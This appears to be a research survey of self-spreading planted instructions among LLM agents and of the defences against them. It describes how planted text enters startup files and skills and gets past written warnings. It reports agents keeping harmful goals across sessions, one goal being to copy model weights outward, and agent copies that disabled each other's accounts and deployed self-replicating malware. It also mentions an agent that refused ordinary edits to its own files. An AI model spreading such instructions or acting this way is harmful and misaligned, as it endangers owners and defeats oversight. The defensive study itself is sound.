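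If researchers knew who exchanges messages and files with whom, they could replace the average with the actual pattern. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, by Draief and colleagues, does this for machines that become immune once cleaned. In that model, an outbreak that starts small stays small if the ratio of the cure rate to the infection rate is above the network's spectral radius, a number calculated from its pattern of connections. If every agent has five connections, the spectral radius is 5, and adding hubs raises it. To apply this to agents, researchers would have to collect message logs and file-sharing records across many owners, which raises privacy problems but wouldn't require the contents of the messages.

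The success rate may also change as the instruction spreads. On AgentWorm's direct route, it was 96 per cent in single trials with MiniMax but averaged 74 per cent per hop in longer chains. The rate fell less for the action texts in the chain experiments, but Papadopoulos and colleagues caution that their error bars are conditional on the previous hop and so understate the uncertainty about later hops.

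A steady decline in the success rate would matter more than a low starting rate. If each infected agent has four contacts, and success starts at 55 per cent but drift reduces it by a fifth at every hop, the number of new infections per infected agent falls from 2.2 to 1.8, 1.4, 1.1 and then 0.9. The outbreak peaks at about six new cases in the fourth generation and then shrinks without any cleanup. Researchers can distinguish a declining rate from a constant one only by measuring long chains, which should pass through busy agents and channels with people in them.

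Nobody has measured how soon owners notice an infected agent, and the cleanup rate probably isn't constant. In the two weeks before the Michelangelo virus was due to activate, people searched their computers more than ever before. They found viruses of all kinds, including about three times as many cases of Stoned as of Michelangelo. Publicity about planted instructions might similarly multiply the cleanup rate overnight. But an infection that causes no obvious trouble can last a long time. White and colleagues explain that many viruses that infected program files stopped Windows 3.1 from starting, so their victims had to remove them, and those viruses nearly vanished. Viruses that infected the startup area of a disk usually left Windows working and came to account for almost 90 per cent of incidents. An instruction that spreads without making agents run harmful commands resembles the second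 kind. To estimate a realistic cleanup rate, researchers would have to follow known infections, or harmless test notes that owners had agreed to, until somebody removed them.

Cleanup also works better when people coordinate it. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) recommends that an organisation report and respond to viruses centrally. When staff find one infected machine, they can then check the others it has been in contact with before those reinfect it. The SIS formula can't represent this because it treats each cleanup as an isolated event.

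The no-threshold result also assumes that a cleaned agent can catch the same instruction again immediately. Alun Lloyd objected to this assumption in eWeek's *Under the Microscope*, since most people who recover from a virus have some immunity to it. An agent whose owner only deletes the text is as vulnerable as before, but one whose owner also turns on a sandbox may be immune. With a reproduction number of 2.2 and uniform mixing, the infection settles at 55 per cent of agents if cleaned agents stay vulnerable, as in an SIS model. If every cleaned agent becomes immune, about 84 per cent catch the infection at some point, but it eventually dies out. Researchers could find out which applies by cleaning infected agents the way owners actually do, then exposing them to the same text again.

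Each of AgentWorm's curves assumes that all 40,000 agents behave like a single model or like the average of five. Real agents run on many models, and an instruction that works on one may fail on another. In the chain experiments, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune while GPT-5.4 was not. Agents on resistant models have the same effect on the spread as immune ones, so a prediction needs each model's share of agents in use and the success rate for every pairing of sender and recipient. Those shares also change over time. The Stoned virus declined in the 1990s largely because it could infect only disks in a PC's first drive, and new PCs had a different size of drive there. An instruction tuned to one model could similarly die out when owners upgrade, or spread again if the next model is more likely to follow it.

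## Tests of warnings, restricted tools and sandboxes

An owner who cannot switch to a more resistant model can still make an agent harder to infect by adding a warning to its startup file, removing some of its tools or running it in a sandbox. These defences act on different steps of the cycle of exposure, storage, reloading and transmission. A warning depends on the model refusing to store the text or pass it on. A sandbox that discards file changes prevents storage whatever the model does, and an agent without messaging tools cannot transmit the text by message. Blocking an agent from running commands stops none of the four steps and only prevents the damage an infected agent would do with those commands.

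### A warning about instructions that spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a warning in their chain experiments by adding one paragraph to OpenClaw's default startup text. The paragraph described "mind viruses" as thoughts or goals that try to spread themselves. The simple sign it gave for recognising one was a request to do something and then pass it on to the next agent. Warned agents were supposed to refuse such requests and help stop the spread. The researchers used their first draft of the paragraph without trying to improve it.

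The four action texts stopped spreading among warned agents. The researchers then repeated their automated search for effective texts against warned agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model that rewrote the texts could read the failed conversations, which showed what the texts had to overcome. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond one hop, and most had failed to persuade even the first agent. Occasionally a warned agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the instruction on.

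Papadopoulos and colleagues have a plausible explanation for this. In their experiments, a text kept spreading only if the request to pass it on was explicit and central, because agents dropped anything vaguer after a hop or two. An attacker who wants the text to spread therefore has to state the request openly, which triggers the warning. This reasoning applies less well to AgentWorm's skill route, where an infected agent only has to recommend a skill, which looks much more like ordinary advice, and the marketplace delivers the full text.

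The search was also fairly short. It tried 150 texts against one small model, which cannot establish that no text would get through. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed 4,002 trial runs to find wording that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, although runs and texts are not the same unit. The search also rarely produced subtle texts, and the researchers accept that an attack might persuade a model to ignore its startup file. They expect that defenders could counter any such attack with a small change to the warning, but this would help only after somebody had noticed the attack and owners had updated their agents.

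The tests covered instructions to act, so they don't show whether the warning would stop a belief that spreads without an explicit request. They also did not measure how often warned agents reject legitimate requests. For example, a team might ask an agent to adopt a new deadline and tell the other agents about it, which fits the warning's description of a mind virus. In one published conversation, a warned agent apologised in case the message it had rejected was a genuine test.

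### Warned agents that cleaned infected ones

In many of the meetings, the warned agent persuaded the infected agent to remove the planted text from its startup file. The warning in effect spread to one infected agent whose owner had never installed it. That agent replaced the planted text with an account of what had happened and new rules for itself: it would no longer blindly follow instructions from its startup file, would assume that its files could be compromised, and would consult other agents when unsure.

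This helps defenders, but the cure relied on the same weakness as the infection, since a stranger persuaded an agent to rewrite its startup file. An attacker could disguise a planted instruction as a cure. The cleaned agent's rule about consulting other agents would then increase the risk if the agent it consulted was infected. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not report how often cleaning succeeded or whether cleaned agents cleaned others.

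*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an earlier example of this kind of immunity. Peigné and colleagues had seven agents run a simulated chemical research facility, where one compromised agent sent the others malicious instructions that could lead to an explosion. The researchers "vaccinated" the agents by adding an invented memory of safely refusing such an instruction. In a second version, the memory also included warning the other agents.

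The facility avoided an explosion in 76.7 per cent of runs without a vaccine, 83.3 per cent with the simple vaccine and 90 per cent with the version that included warnings. The improvement was much smaller than in *Mind Viruses*. Unlike the chain experiments, this study also tested whether added caution made the agents less cooperative. It found no noticeable effect, as they accepted harmless but unusual requests about 87 per cent of the time with or without a vaccine.

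### Three levels of written caution

Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results when they tested written warnings against AgentWorm. They took the wording from advice published by OpenClaw users and arranged it in three levels, each including the one before. The lowest level was general caution, such as asking before acting and never running commands from untrusted content. The next added a rule that web pages, e-mails, documents and other people's messages are data and never instructions. The highest level added rules specifically to protect the startup files. They prohibited the agent from changing its own files because of a message, a web page or a skill's setup steps, and required it to report such requests.

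| Written caution | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Outside content is data | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Startup files protected | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

The percentages show how often the worm completed its full cycle on four models. Only the highest level of warning clearly reduced this rate. Each level seems to have had 60 of the 180 trials with warnings, 20 for each route, since every route's figure is a multiple of 5 per cent. With 60 trials, a result of 55 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 43 to 67 per cent, which includes the 65 per cent for agents with no warning. The range for the 53 per cent at the next level also includes 65 per cent, but only just. At the highest level, the plausible range is about 26 to 49 per cent.

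Success on the skill route rose from 65 to 75 per cent when the researchers added the rule about data. They attribute the rise to the planted text already being among the agent's trusted files, but if each figure comes from 20 trials, the difference is only two trials, and chance could explain it.

General advice may do little because this attack does not look like the ones the advice describes. The rule about data gave the example of content that tells an agent to ignore its previous instructions, but AgentWorm's messages resembled routine setup steps for a new team member. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly reports that the most effective injections outside the laboratory increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through deception.

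### Why the two studies disagree

The warnings differ most obviously in their wording. The *Mind Viruses* paragraph warned agents about requests to pass something on, while none of the three AgentWorm warning levels mentioned spreading. AgentWorm's planted text openly included such a request, so the *Mind Viruses* paragraph might have worked against it, but neither study tested the other's warning.

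The two studies also tested different models. *Mind Viruses* mainly used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while the AgentWorm trials used MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. The same warning will work better on a model that follows its owner's rules more reliably. No model was tested with both studies' warnings, so nobody can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the wording.

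The route of entry explains only part of the gap. The agents in *Mind Viruses* met through messages, while AgentWorm did best through skills, where a user expects the agent to follow setup steps. But even by direct message, AgentWorm succeeded in 35 per cent of trials against the strongest warning. Its infected agents also had up to three attempts at each target, compared with a single meeting in the *Mind Viruses* chain. If the attempts were independent, a 37 per cent success rate over three would correspond to about 14 per cent for one (1 − 0.63^(1/3)), which is still far from immunity.

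Zhang and colleagues emphasise where the planted text ends up. In the records of failed defences, the model typically read the protective rule and the planted text in the same startup file, gave them equal authority, and followed the planted text, which had more concrete steps. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memories, similarly points out that once any text is stored in memory, the software loads it as part of the system prompt, so defences that inspect web pages and other tool results no longer apply. Training a model to trust the system prompt more than other text then helps the attacker.

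This explains why an infected agent stays infected, but not how the text got into the file when a rule there prohibited the change. The published results give only full-cycle rates for the warnings, so they do not show whether fewer agents stored the text. They also leave out carriers, which spread the text without running the payload.

Planted text can be removed even after it reaches the startup file. In *Mind Viruses*, some infected agents removed it after a conversation with a warned agent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted it without having been warned. A warning is likely to work best when it is given before infection to a model that already follows its owner's rules well. It should cover requests to pass text on as well as requests to change files.

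### Blocking commands

Zhang and colleagues also tested two of OpenClaw's built-in controls, which work outside the model and so do not depend on its judgement. One is the sandbox, and the other restricts the commands an agent can run, either by disabling them completely or by allowing only those on a list.

| Control | Stored the text | Ran the payload | Passed the text on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
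| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Commands blocked | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both controls score zero overall, although an instruction spreads almost as well with commands blocked as with no control at all. A successful trial needed all three steps, so a defence that prevents any one of them scores zero. Blocking commands prevented only the payload, because the agent edits its startup file and sends messages with separate tools that the restriction doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues point this out and warn against relying on the overall score.

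It is unclear whether the 70 per cent is based on 20 trials or 180. Even with only 20, the true rate is probably at least about half, which is more than enough for an instruction to keep spreading among agents that each have several contacts.

The zero result for running the payload may overstate the protection. Zhang and colleagues say their third payload, which fetches orders from a web address, does not need commands and would still work if commands were blocked. In the defence trials, however, this payload did use a command. An agent that opened the same address with its web tool would presumably still have received the orders.

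Blocking commands is still worthwhile because it protects the owner's computer from much of the harm. It complements the *Mind Viruses* warning, because in the rare cases where that warning failed, agents performed the action but then refused to pass it on. Using both would give an owner some protection against each kind of failure, although neither study tested the combination. The command controls also have to work as the owner expects. Zhang and colleagues cite a public bug report in which an owner permanently approved one harmless command and, in doing so, also approved the program that an agent can use to run any other command.

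### A sandbox that discards file changes

With OpenClaw's sandbox turned on, all the agent's tools, including the file editor, ran inside a temporary container. An agent could still agree to adopt the planted text and write it to what looked like its startup file, but this changed only the container's copy, which the software deleted at the end of the session. The next session loaded the original file. The result was therefore the same for every model, route and payload, and a few trials were enough to confirm that the mechanism worked.

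The zero result for transmission applies only to new conversations, because Zhang and colleagues looked for the planted text after the sandbox had discarded it. Until a session ends, the text is still in the model's context, and the agent could repeat it to others. This matters more in long sessions, such as a Hermes Agent conversation that continues for weeks. A sandbox also does not remove text that was in the startup file before the owner turned the sandbox on, and its protection fails if an attack can escape from the container.

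A disposable sandbox seriously limits an agent that is meant to learn, because memory notes, self-written skills and corrections to faulty procedures all depend on file changes that outlast the session. As Zhang and colleagues describe the sandbox, even a spreadsheet the owner asked for would be lost unless the agent delivered it some other way.

The researchers recommend turning the sandbox on by default. They surveyed public configurations and found none that used it. But they measured only how well the sandbox stopped the worm, not how much it reduced the agent's usefulness. An owner who wants a coding assistant to remember a project's conventions might reasonably reject a setting that erases them every evening.

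These trials did not test compromises, such as an owner discarding changes to startup files and skills but keeping ordinary project files. A planted instruction could then survive only in files that the software does not load automatically, and in the chain experiments, agents with the text in such files infected others much less often. The owner's agent would keep its work but could not improve its standing rules. Keeping its memory notes too would preserve more of what it learned, but Hermes Agent loads those notes at the start of every session, so it would also load any planted instruction in them.

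Another option is to use two agents, one that reads web pages and strangers' messages in a disposable sandbox and one that keeps long-term files and works only with trusted material. The second agent would still need reports from the first, and those reports could carry the planted text. The sandbox cannot prevent this, because it keeps or discards files regardless of whether their contents came from the owner or an attacker.

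### Turning off file access or messages

Zha and Wang tested a more selective restriction on one of their three frameworks by turning off the agents' permission to write files, send messages, or both, while keeping the attack the same.

| Permissions | Instruction persisted | Instruction spread |
|---|---|---|
| Files and messages allowed | Yes | Yes |
| Messages turned off | Yes | No |
| File writing turned off | No | Yes |
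| Both turned off | No | No |

Only the last setting prevented both outcomes, but according to Zha and Wang it also prevented the agents from doing normal work. They conclude that permissions are too coarse, because an agent uses the same permission to save a helpful note as to save a planted one. They propose rules that track untrusted text through the system, and formally prove what those rules would prevent.

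The row for file writing confirms the qualification about sandboxes. An agent that cannot save an instruction can still pass it on while the text is in its context. A chain of agents that spreads an instruction this way is more fragile, because each agent has to pass the text on before its session ends.

The results are given only as yes or no, without the number of trials, so they cannot show whether a setting made an attack rarer without stopping it. "Spread" here means spread through messages. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* could not message each other, but an instruction still passed between them in files their users exchanged. Turning off messages therefore does not stop an instruction from spreading through a shared folder that the agent can still access.

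Whether the claim about normal work holds also depends on the agent's job. An assistant that manages a calendar and answers e-mail is useless without either permission. An agent that reads contracts and answers its owner's questions about them may need neither, so the strictest setting would be a good choice for it. The difficult cases are agents that learn from outside material and also talk to other agents, because they need both permissions for the same task.

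An agent that loses a tool may also switch to another for the same purpose. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* tested this by removing the memory tool from agents that had a harmful goal. Their file system still persisted between sessions, and they wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74 per cent of sessions, about as often as they had stored it in memory before. The goals came from the researchers' prompts, not from an outsider's message, but agents would probably store a planted instruction in a similar way.

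Removing the tool still cut the share of runs in which a later session acted on the goal, from 71 per cent to 11 per cent in the same cases. Most of the reduction came at the reloading step, because the software loaded memory automatically but an agent had to find and open a file. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, wrote the goal to a file in all 20 scenarios, but a later session acted on it in only six. Results varied widely. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, a later session acted on the goal in all but one of the scenarios where it had done so with memory. A determined attacker might also succeed in more than 11 per cent of runs, because the researchers had chosen their prompts for agents with memory and did not search for better ones.

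### Models that refuse to spread instructions

If a model's training makes it refuse self-spreading text, its owner does not need to write a warning, which an attacker could delete from a file. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 to an agent that always has their warning in its system prompt. Developers are also training models directly against injections. OpenAI credits its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with a sixfold reduction in GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the company's hardest test of direct injection. Luna, a model from the same family, still passed on planted text after a long search for effective wording.

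A model that refuses text openly asking to be copied may still follow other stored instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually refused self-replicating texts in the chain experiments, but of the ten models that *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* tested in full, it had the highest rate of harmful goals carrying over between sessions. When the first session had an explicit harmful goal, a later session with no such goal carried it out in 85 per cent of runs, compared with 21 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The later session only had to follow a note in its memory, not copy it, so a tendency to refuse self-replicating text would not apply.

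Some models eventually recognised a bad note. One test placed unrelated sessions between the one that stored a harmful goal and the one that could act on it. In one case the goal was to copy the model's own weights to an outside machine, and in the eleventh unrelated session Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the note malicious and recorded a warning against it. But in five of the eight cases where memory grew substantially, the harmful goal remained almost fully effective after 100 sessions. It faded in the other three, which were the most harmful in the test. In one of those three, the model never rejected the note, which seems to have lost its effect as other notes accumulated.

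A model may also refuse a stranger's self-replicating text and still write self-replicating software for its own purposes. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 on an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting jobs. Each had to convert a shared program to a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents decided that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts and deployed self-replicating malware. Nobody had planted an instruction to do this, so a model trained only to distrust other agents' requests would have had no request to refuse.

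Training a model to be more suspicious can also interfere with ordinary work. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on seven research tasks, reports that in early trials Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the files in its own workspace for untrusted outside code that needed a malware check, then refused to edit them and made no progress. The developers did not report how often this happened. To deal with it, they added a paragraph to every agent's instructions explaining that the files belonged to the agent and that it should ignore internal reminders to the contrary. This was reasonable in a controlled benchmark, but an owner who added the same paragraph to a startup file would be telling the agent to trust any planted text already in its workspace.

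## What can be proved about detecting and blocking spread

Experiments can show that a defence stopped the attacks researchers tried. Showing that it stops every attack of some kind requires a proof, and the proof holds only if its assumptions do. The best-known theorem about computer viruses, from 1984, is that no program can identify all of them. Zha and Wang could prove a positive result about agents because their defence tracks where text came from and limits what an agent can do after reading it, rather than trying to recognise harmful text.

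### Why no program can identify every virus

*Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments*, which Fred Cohen wrote in 1984 and published in a journal in 1987, defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

No detector can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus. If such a detector existed, it would fail on a program Cohen describes, which runs the detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the result implies. The program infects nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus and infects other programs if the detector classifies it as not a virus, so the classification is wrong in both cases.

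Detecting a virus by watching what a program does runs into the same problem as examining its code. Cohen's example is a compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, although this is a normal use of a compiler. Whether it copies itself depends on its input, so the detector would have to judge the input by its appearance, as it would when examining a program's code.

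The theorem rules out only a detector that never raises a false alarm and never misses a virus. A detector that flags everything misses no viruses, but it is useless. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), he also points out that for any particular virus there is a detector that catches it, and for any particular detector there is a virus that evades it. The later contest between antivirus scanners and Word macro viruses largely followed this pattern.

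Cohen's argument applies directly to scripts inside a skill, since they are programs. It applies less exactly to plain text, because Cohen's program always does the opposite of what the detector predicts, whereas models respond to the same text in different ways. Whether a text is self-propagating therefore depends on the model, its tools and how often the copying must succeed. Once these are specified, a tester could run the text many times in a sandbox and estimate how often it copies itself. Cohen's theorem does not prevent this, but the estimate would hold only for the conditions tested.

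Open-source licences are a textual counterpart to Cohen's compiler. Many require anyone who copies the software to copy the licence notice too. An agent that complies is spreading a text that requires its own copying, and the agent's owner would want it to. A detector would have to judge whether the copying is wanted, which depends on facts outside the text.

### Three conditions that let a virus spread

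Cohen also showed that a virus can spread as far as information can flow if people share information, recipients can pass on what they receive, and their computers can treat any information as a program. If Ana can send files to Ben and Ben can send files to Carla, a virus from Ana can reach Carla even if Ben doesn't know he is passing it on.

Agents meet the third condition unusually well. Cohen wrote that "information only has meaning in its interpretation", and a language model can interpret almost any sentence as an instruction, whereas a Word virus needed a macro.

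Removing the first condition means isolating every user. Removing the third means using software with a few fixed functions, such as a mail program that can only display messages. Cohen considered both solutions workable in limited settings but unacceptable for most work. The remaining option was to limit how information is passed on, and he described two such limits.

One way to limit spread is for the software to count how many times people have shared a file and refuse any file whose count exceeds a chosen number. Anything made from several files takes the highest count among them. The other way is to keep a list of everyone who has influenced each file. The software could then let Ana open Carla's file only if Ben had also handled it, which would make Ben a reviewer.

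Both are early forms of taint label, and Cohen identified their main weakness. Working out exactly which inputs influenced which outputs takes too much computation to be practical, so the software has to overestimate that influence. It labels any file that outside material might have influenced, then labels everything made from that file. If one file in ten were labelled and each session opened five at random, about 41 per cent of sessions would read at least one labelled file (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41), and everything those sessions wrote would be labelled too. Cohen concluded that such systems drift towards isolation.

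The label also has to record how trustworthy the information is, because rules that protect secrets don't keep out untrusted instructions. In 1984 Cohen demonstrated a virus on a computer whose security rules prevented users without clearance from reading secret information. The virus moved from lower to higher security levels without exploiting any flaw, because the rules allowed information to flow in that direction.

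### Zha and Wang's four controls

Zha and Wang apply this kind of tracking to agents. Their defence is meant to break the three-step pattern described earlier:

tainted write ≺ exposed read ≺ high-risk action

A write is *tainted* if the text comes from an attacker or another outside source, or from a model that has already read such text. A read is *exposed* if it puts the file's contents, or a free-form description of them, in front of the model or other software that acts on them. If a trusted program reads the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code, the read is *opaque* and the software allows it. An action is *high-risk* if it could store, carry out or pass on the outside text. Running a command, sending a message and changing trusted memory are all high-risk.

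The software handles startup files most strictly. The agent cannot change them while it runs, and the owner changes them through a separate channel, such as a signed update.

One defence lets the agent write ordinary files but labels them as tainted if the model has read outside text. The software then blocks the agent from opening a tainted file while the agent can take high-risk actions. A compiler or format checker can still process the file, because the model doesn't see the contents.

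The agent can propose any memory note, but it goes into a separate store that no session loads automatically. The model cannot approve its own proposals. The software moves a note into trusted memory only if it fits a fixed form, comes from an allowed source, and has a permitted scope, limited authority and an expiry date. A record of the user's time zone might qualify, but a command or a free-form instruction for future sessions would not.

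These controls cannot prevent an agent's first exposure to outside text, because the agent must read such text when its owner asks about a web page or an e-mail. The software lets the model read the text, then marks it as *contaminated* and blocks high-risk actions. The model can still summarise the page and write labelled files. It can take high-risk actions again only after the software clears its context or a check outside the model removes the mark.

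### The proof and its assumptions

According to the theorem, these controls prevent an attacker's text from completing the pattern through any sequence of files or agents. The proof has two cases, depending on how the text reaches the model.

In one case, the text comes from a file that an agent wrote earlier. That file has a taint label, so the software blocks the read and the text never reaches the model. Copying the text through several files first does not help the attacker, because the last file has a label too.

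In the other case, the text comes directly from outside, so there was no earlier write to label. The software allows the read, marks the model as contaminated and refuses any later high-risk action. If the model writes the text to an ordinary file, the software labels the file, and any later attempt to read it falls under the first case.

The reasoning is simple and, given the definitions, mostly convincing. It rests on four assumptions:

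- Every exposed read and every high-risk action passes through the software's checks. An agent that could open a file some other way would escape them.
- Labels last from one session to the next and stay with a file even if somebody renames it.
- The files that start with a clean label really are clean. If a startup file already contained a planted instruction when the owner turned the defence on, sealing the file would preserve the instruction.
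- Only something outside the model can clear a label. Otherwise, planted text could persuade the model to clear it.

The proof also assumes that the software refuses high-risk actions outright, although elsewhere Zha and Wang allow it to ask for approval. If someone can approve an action, the guarantee depends on their decision. Neither case of the proof covers trusted memory, through which outside information can lose its label. The theorem therefore assumes that the memory rules never accept a note that the model would follow as an instruction.

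A larger gap concerns ordinary documents. Suppose Ana's assistant reads an infected report and drafts a new one that contains the same instruction. Zha and Wang let a contaminated model write ordinary files, so the assistant has taken no high-risk action. Ana then e-mails the draft to Ben, whose assistant reads it and copies the instruction into his next report. The instruction spreads from document to document, as in the Copilot demonstration, without completing the pattern that the theorem forbids. The controls would still prevent either assistant from acting on the instruction in more dangerous ways, but the instruction could eventually reach an agent without those controls. Cohen set aside a similar route, which he called "the covert channel through the user".

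Zha and Wang tested the defence on one of their three frameworks. They report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and did not disrupt legitimate work, but they do not say how many attacks or ordinary tasks they tried. They also postponed publishing the detailed policies and the measurements of added delay until the affected developers had time to respond. How much the defence slows or disrupts agents is therefore largely unknown.

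### An agent that learns from a web page

The drawback would affect agents like the one mentioned at the start, which spent Monday afternoon working out how to put a company's website online. Suppose it learned the procedure from a hosting company's setup guide.

When the agent opens the guide, the software marks the agent's model as contaminated. The agent can then explain the steps to its owner, but it needs approval to run the commands. It can save the steps in an ordinary, labelled file but not in trusted memory, because the memory rules exclude free-form instructions for future sessions, such as procedures.

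On Tuesday, a new session starts with full powers, and the software blocks it from opening the file. The agent could give up its powers and read the steps, but then it couldn't publish the website. It can use what it learned only if a person or a program outside the model checks the steps and clears the label.

One check is little work for a procedure that the agent will use a hundred times, but checking becomes a much larger burden if the agent writes ten procedures a day and never reuses most of them. OpenClaw's background review, which saves skills without asking by default, could no longer do so after a session that involved web pages. Zha and Wang acknowledge that their memory rules may make free-form memory less expressive. That would be a serious loss for an agent whose purpose is to write its own procedures.

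Zha and Wang's rules would also hinder agents that work together. The rules treat other agents' messages as an outside source and sending a message as a high-risk action. Read strictly, they would require approval before an agent could reply to another agent. Developers could exempt trusted agents, but a trusted agent that became infected could then pass the instruction on.

### Whether labels survive a summary

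The assumption that labels persist is hard to satisfy when a model rewrites its own notes. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains that labels can disappear when a model paraphrases or combines its sources, but treating everything derived from an untrusted source as untrusted could prevent much of the agent's useful work.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, had six small models condense outside material into memory notes and measured how often the notes lost track of its source. Among the harmful cases based on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, 96 to 100 per cent produced notes that presented the material as the user's own history or usual way of working. For example, a web page's suggestion to resume some workflow could become a note that the user follows that workflow. The models had no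 instructions to keep track of sources, so the rates are probably lower in more careful software.

Their remedy is to store the label in a record that the model cannot edit, and never to let a summary raise it:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among its sources

If the user said one thing and a web page said another, a claim that rests on both gets only the web page's authority.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) reports a computer check of a similar rule in every state of a small, simplified memory system with three slots and at most two sessions. Defences that relied on a note's wording, or on a link to its source that a summary could break, failed in at least one sequence of events. A defence that permanently set a note's label when the agent first wrote it held in all 3,270 states. Louck extends the result to larger systems partly by hand, so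 the computer check does not cover every size.

Louck also tested the defence on eight language models. When attackers disguised the origin of their text, for instance by having the agent summarise it, 68 per cent of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none against the defended one. Each check took about 1.3 millionths of a second, while asking a model whether a note looked malicious took about two seconds. Processing time is therefore unlikely to be the main drawback of labels in Zha and Wang's defence either.

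The greater drawback is how often the user must confirm actions. Under Louck's rules, an agent can act on outside information only if two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that particular action. Louck reports that the defence allowed 100 per cent of the legitimate actions supported by two such sources. All other legitimate actions had to wait for the user, and a procedure from a single web page would usually have to wait too. Louck also leaves out memory shared between agents, so the result does not cover spread from one agent to another.

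### Keeping outside text away from the model that plans

Another approach is to prevent the model that chooses the actions from reading outside text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Ben a summary of some meeting notes. The planning model sees only this request and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Ben. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools.

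An instruction hidden in the notes might corrupt the summary, but it cannot add a recipient, because the program is already fixed. CaMeL also labels each piece of information with its source and who may read it, and can check these labels against a policy before each tool call. This general method is called information-flow control. FIDES, a related design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also tracks labels and hides selected information from the planner.

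CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend to a group of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a coordinating agent that included a summary in a request to another agent. The summary contained an instruction that an attacker had hidden in the source material. The receiving agent's planning model treated the whole message as coming from its user, so the agent carried out the attacker's instruction even though both agents had followed CaMeL's rules.

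The repair sends requests and outside information separately. The receiving planner reads the request but can only refer to the outside information by name, without reading it. Across five models, the average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9 per cent without CaMeL to 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the repaired version. The agents also completed a smaller share of ordinary tasks.

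| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (45 tasks without refusals) | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28% | 13% | 7% |

Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any results, so it could not add steps that the results showed were needed. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in success rate as modest for the strongest models. That is fair for Fable 5 in this table, but on a second set of tasks, about industrial equipment, its success rate fell from 88 to 68 per cent, while GPT-5.5's fell from 88 to 80 per cent.

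These figures also leave out the drop in performance from policy checks, which the researchers had turned off. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the checks on. CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 37.5 per cent of the ordinary tasks, about half as many as without the checks.

Garby and colleagues also found errors in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program might change a variable only if a secret condition is false. If the condition is true, the unchanged variable reveals the secret, but CaMeL does not label the variable because the program never changed it. To rule out such errors, they designed a small programming language for agents. Their computer-checked proof shows that if a program in this language never lifts a label, changing the untrusted input cannot change the probabilities of the outcomes that labels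 protect, apart from whether the program finishes. An agent written in this language completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

None of these designs yet covers the setup used in most worm experiments, where agents with lasting memories exchange messages or files as equals. Peters-Gill and colleagues' guarantee applies to a hierarchy in which each agent takes requests from only one other agent, and they leave shared memory and conversations between equals to future work.

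The two attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent show a limit that better tracking would not overcome. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had to remove the label from the file to do the task. When the researchers prevented it from removing labels, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer do the legitimate task either. Learning a procedure from a web page is the same kind of task, because the owner wants the agent to follow instructions that somebody else wrote. Even if a label marks those instructions as coming from outside, somebody still has to decide whether they are safe to follow.

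## Reviewing, quarantining and withdrawing procedures that agents write

Suppose the agent learned how to put a website online on Monday from the hosting company's setup guide, and somebody had planted a line in that guide. Because of that line, the agent's new skill ends with an instruction to copy the whole procedure into the team's shared notes for other agents to follow. This step looks helpful and the rest of the skill is useful, so the owner would not want to reject everything the agent learned that day.

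OpenClaw and Hermes Agent both have controls that could stop this skill, but by default neither holds it for approval. The table draws on OpenClaw's documentation from late November 2026 and on Nous Research's *Curator*, a guide to how Hermes Agent maintains its skills.

| Control | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a new skill for approval | Optional, for background reviews only | Optional, for every change the agent makes to a skill |
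| Scan what the agent writes | Refuses to save a skill with a critical finding | Has a separate setting for this |
| Log changes | Latest 500 per agent | All changes, up to a size limit |
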